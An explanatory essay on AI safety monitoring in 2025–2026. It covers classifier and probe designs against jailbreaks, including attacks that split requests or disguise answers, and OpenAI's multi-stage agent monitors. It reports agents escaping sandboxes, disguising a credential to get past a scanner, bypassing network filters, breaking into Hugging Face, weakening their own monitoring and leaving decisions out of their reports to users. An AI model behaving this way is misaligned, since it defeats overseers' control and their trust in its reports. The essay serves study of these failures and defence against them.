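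The prototype refused too many harmless requests for normal use, so Sharma and colleagues built a second version and tested it automatically on jailbreaks kept out of its training. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without them. If every attempt that was not refused counts as a success, the classifiers stopped about 94% of the attacks that the model alone would have let through. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. The second version did not go through the 3,000 hours of attacks used to test the prototype.

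A refusal rate of 0.38% matters because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of ten million exchanges are attacks. The classifiers would stop about 94 of them and turn away about 38,000 harmless requests. The model might have refused some of those 94 attacks without the classifiers.

### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack on the 2025 design, which worked because each classifier checked only part of the exchange. One splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, so the classifier that checks requests doesn't flag it. The other gets the model to disguise its answer, so the text looks harmless to a classifier that checks it without the question.

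These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions on a difficult science test, but only 49% under one disguising method and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two methods is concerning because attackers can look for one that reduces the model's accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design in 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Cunningham and colleagues count a weakness as serious if it gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the normal detail. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are so small that chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in four even if the two designs were equally strong. The explanation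 of why more context should help is more convincing than these results.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. Running it on every conversation would have used a lot of compute to find a few attacks.

### A cheap check before a costly one

Anthropic reduced the cost by putting a smaller classifier first. It reads every exchange, and only the suspicious ones go to the larger classifier. The small one costs about a third as much to run and passes on about 10% of the traffic. The average cost is therefore

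1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

of what the larger classifier would cost on everything. More than three-quarters of that is the first check, so the next step was to make the first check much cheaper.

The 2026 system uses a linear probe. A language model turns the text it reads and writes into a large set of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It averages its scores over recent tokens, so one odd word is less likely to set it off. The guarded model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

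In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and refuses if the combined score is too high. It refuses 0.05% of all requests, which is fewer than one in 100 of those sent to the classifier.

The first check can raise many false alarms because each one costs some computing and doesn't interrupt the user. Missing an attack is more serious. For the two stages together,

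coverage = share of attacks the probe passes on × share of those that the second stage stops.

If the probe sends 98% of attacks to the second stage, and the second stage stops 97% of those, together they stop about 95% of attacks. Even a perfect second stage could not raise that figure above 98%. Engineers therefore set the probe's threshold low so that it misses fewer attacks.

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. It gives computing costs relative to the 2025 type of design.

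| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their newer build of the old design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop in refusals therefore came before the probe and the exchange classifier were introduced. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

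Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final test, which took about 1,700 hours. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the random tests that engineers can run on a reactor's shutdown system. Those tests work because their demands resemble the real ones, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for the rare demand on which the system fails and can share it once it is found. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

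Other companies have adopted the same arrangement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's models, traces it to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. In that method, a layer that needed little computation quickly rejected most candidates and left the doubtful ones to slower software.

### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI uses agents for its own programming work and has monitored them since before the incidents of summer 2026. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, triggered an alert of moderate severity, and none reached the highest level. The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported themselves, but employees can report only what they notice, so this doesn't show what share of all problems it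 caught. It reviewed actions after they had happened, so it could not stop them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that exposed the limits of checking actions one at a time. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was instructed to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website. In another, an automatic scanner blocked it from using a login credential, and it disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it.

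OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour, so the company paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a new monitor. While the scanner had checked whether a single action was allowed, the new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a security boundary.

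When the monitor finds such signs, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. A pause is a mild intervention because the work is still there when the user returns. But the user also wants the task finished, and after many false alarms might dismiss a real one without much thought. OpenAI says that its first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't give a false alarm rate.

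To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. It published no percentages. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the comparison is less exact than the one by Terrosi and colleagues, who replayed the same recorded commands with their car's monitor switched on.

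The severity ratings also deserve some caution. One "low-severity" case was a command that would have shut down every program the agent had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out.

After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards succeed. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the company for its pause and candour, and accepts monitoring as an extra layer, but rejects it as a medium- or long-term solution for a model that breaks restrictions whenever it can and keeps getting better at it. Mowshowitz argues that fixing each incident separately leaves the cause in place.

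The simulated car gives some support to this objection. OpenAI trains and tests its models on the misbehaviour it has detected. If this mainly removes the kinds of misbehaviour its monitors recognise, the monitors will miss a larger share of what remains. No published figures show whether this is happening.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's monitors for this kind of misbehaviour were not running during those evaluations, so they could not have detected it.

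On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the July incident and early evidence about the hacking abilities of its coming model Astra.

OpenAI used the time to strengthen both fixed limits and learned monitors. It isolated programs written by models more strictly and blocked more routes to the internet, so that one breach would not be enough to get out. In the extended monitoring, classifiers that need little compute read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that need more. The investigators read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes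 about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors.

If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping when in doubt is sensible, and it is much safer here than on a motorway, although it can waste expensive computing time.

The delay is still long. OpenAI aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes, so an agent might have an hour before anyone stops it, about as long as the long-running model needed to escape. An agent's monitor, like a robot's, needs a margin wide enough to cover its reaction time. Fixed limits can provide that margin by keeping the agent contained while people investigate.

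One such limit failed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and reached the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI also abandoned training that model, even though the training had already penalised such behaviour.

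The monitor detected the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically, as it should have, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

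OpenAI's safety case, the structured argument that its precautions were sufficient, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model could reach the internet, and monitoring detected it when it did. Neither assumption would have mattered much without a working way to stop the run, which is the most basic function of a last barrier and usually the easiest to test.

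OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened security and barred access to the internet.

### The monitor in October 2026

On 29 October OpenAI described the expanded system in more detail. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI explain its four stages:

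| Stage | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Flag anything suspicious, at the price of many false alarms |
| AI reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception and unauthorised actions |
| AI investigator | The agent's full history | Reconstructs events and can run code to check evidence |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The agent's record and separate network logs | Compares the two before deciding whether to alert a person |

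The probes may not recognise new kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that they pass. This is a useful way to find out what a cheap first stage misses. If the probes always miss some kind of misbehaviour and it occurs 20 times, the chance that at least one case reaches the reviewer is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The sample has a 5% chance of including an event that happens only once. It can help engineers improve the monitor, but it is poor protection against a single disastrous act.

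Training runs of the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, are the riskiest activity, so they go straight to the AI reviewer without relying on the probes. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, because a single turn can last much longer than that.

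OpenAI tested the new system on the recorded behaviour from the July incident. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. An hour's delay would have been acceptable in that case. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it designed the system, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result. A test on incidents the designers had not seen would be stronger evidence.

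### Similar models and shared switches

An AI reviewer may be closely related to the agent it watches. OpenAI's earlier monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models. This choice makes sense because a weaker model might not understand what a capable agent is doing. But two models with similar training may overlook the same things, and a model that judges bending a rule acceptable may not flag another model for doing so. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found such overlap even between models from different developers.

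Engineers therefore can't multiply the miss rates of two such monitors to get their combined miss rate, just as they can't multiply the failure rates of two complex shutdown systems. If both monitors miss the same actions, adding the second doesn't reduce the number missed.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that adding a different kind of measurement helps. Across thousands of attempted jailbreaks, their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although both combinations used the same kind of training data. A likely reason is that the classifiers read only the text, while the probe uses the guarded model's internal activity.

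The probe, however, depends on the model it guards. It has no separate source of information, and its weights fit only that model. Further training may change what the same activations mean, so engineers have to test the probe again and probably retrain it. The probe offers a different way to detect danger but is less independent, so it makes more sense alongside a separate classifier than on its own.

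Monitors can also lose their independence during ordinary work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that two agents doing routine engineering tasks weakened the monitoring around them, after reasoning about whether to do so, and did not tell their users. OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in how we enforce monitoring requirements" for work that its agents start. It does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior.

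The agents' motives matter for training, but the monitor needs protection whatever they were. No controller, including an AI agent, should be able to edit its monitor's settings, because it could misuse that ability through a simple misunderstanding. At Sizewell B, for example, the software in the primary shutdown system cannot rewire the secondary one.

OpenAI uses an AI reviewer to approve its agents' actions and has told it to block attempts to disable monitoring. This adds another learned judgement that may be wrong. The company also plans to automatically stop any work that lacks adequate monitoring. That seems the stronger remedy, at least if a small program outside the agent's reach enforces it. Similarly, Sterela's airport robot stops as soon as it loses contact with its operator.

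The outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI says it has fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this. In its own later tests, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that take more effort, which matters because OpenAI had paused its long-running model over its persistence.

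### Whether the agent's reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this reasoning may detect what an agent intends before the agent acts, an advantage that monitors of cars and reactors lack. OpenAI's long-running model wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner. In the cases from October, the agents' reasoning contained a decision that they left out of their reports to users.

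Monitoring models' reasoning works only as long as they don't disguise it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that tested whether they can. The researchers gave more than 13 models instructions about how to reason, such as to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. Most models obeyed less than 10% of the time, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 36.1% of the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking obeyed in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised success by at most four percentage points.

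The result is reassuring about deliberate disguise, but it covers only part of the problem. Avoiding a word throughout a long calculation is different from leaving out one awkward fact, and a model might also take a harmful step without writing anything about it. The study dates from March 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. Among open-weight models, larger ones had more control over their reasoning, but further reinforcement learning reduced that control.

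An agent's reasoning comes from the controller, like the certificates that Jackson and colleagues designed for cars, but no sensor has signed it. If an agent writes that it is about to bypass a restriction, that is a good reason to pause it, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that it is behaving. The last stage of OpenAI's system therefore compares the agent's record with network logs, which show the connections a machine made even if the agent's record omits them, provided the agent can't alter the logs.

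### Fixed limits or learned monitors

The laboratories have practical reasons for relying on learned monitors. Sharma and colleagues want to block dangerous chemistry without blocking chemistry lessons, and no list of words can separate the two. They also need to respond quickly to new attacks, and can do so by changing the constitution and retraining. OpenAI found that an agent can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI also expects that models will soon do most security work and that its protections will therefore improve along with the models they guard.

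Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed layers of simpler guards for cars, called in 2025 for a systems approach to AI safety, in which engineers examine the model together with everything around it, including the other software, the network and the people who respond to alarms. This approach fits OpenAI's experience in 2026. A better classifier would not have helped in July, when the monitors were off, or in September, when the alert came in time but the stop did not work. Staff can find faults like these through ordinary engineering, such as setting off a test alarm every week and timing how long the run takes to stop, much as a power station tests its shutdown equipment.

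Fixed limits and learned monitors address different hazards, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. If the danger is that an agent will reach the internet, cutting the connection is easier to verify than judging what the agent intends. A fixed limit of this kind doesn't work against a harmful answer, because the user is supposed to receive an answer. Its meaning has to be judged, which at present requires a learned classifier.

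Fixed limits are also less attractive when an agent needs what they forbid. OpenAI could block internet access during training because a stored copy of the web was often good enough. A customer's agent may need live connections to book a flight or send an email, and it can do harm through them. Safety then depends more on the monitor, which has less control over these agents. According to OpenAI's guide for software developers, its monitor can stop a conversation only if the customer's software uses certain features that let OpenAI link each request to the previous one. Without those features, the monitor can send an alert, but the agent continues until the customer stops it. Requests made through Chat Completions, another OpenAI interface, get other safety checks but not this monitor.
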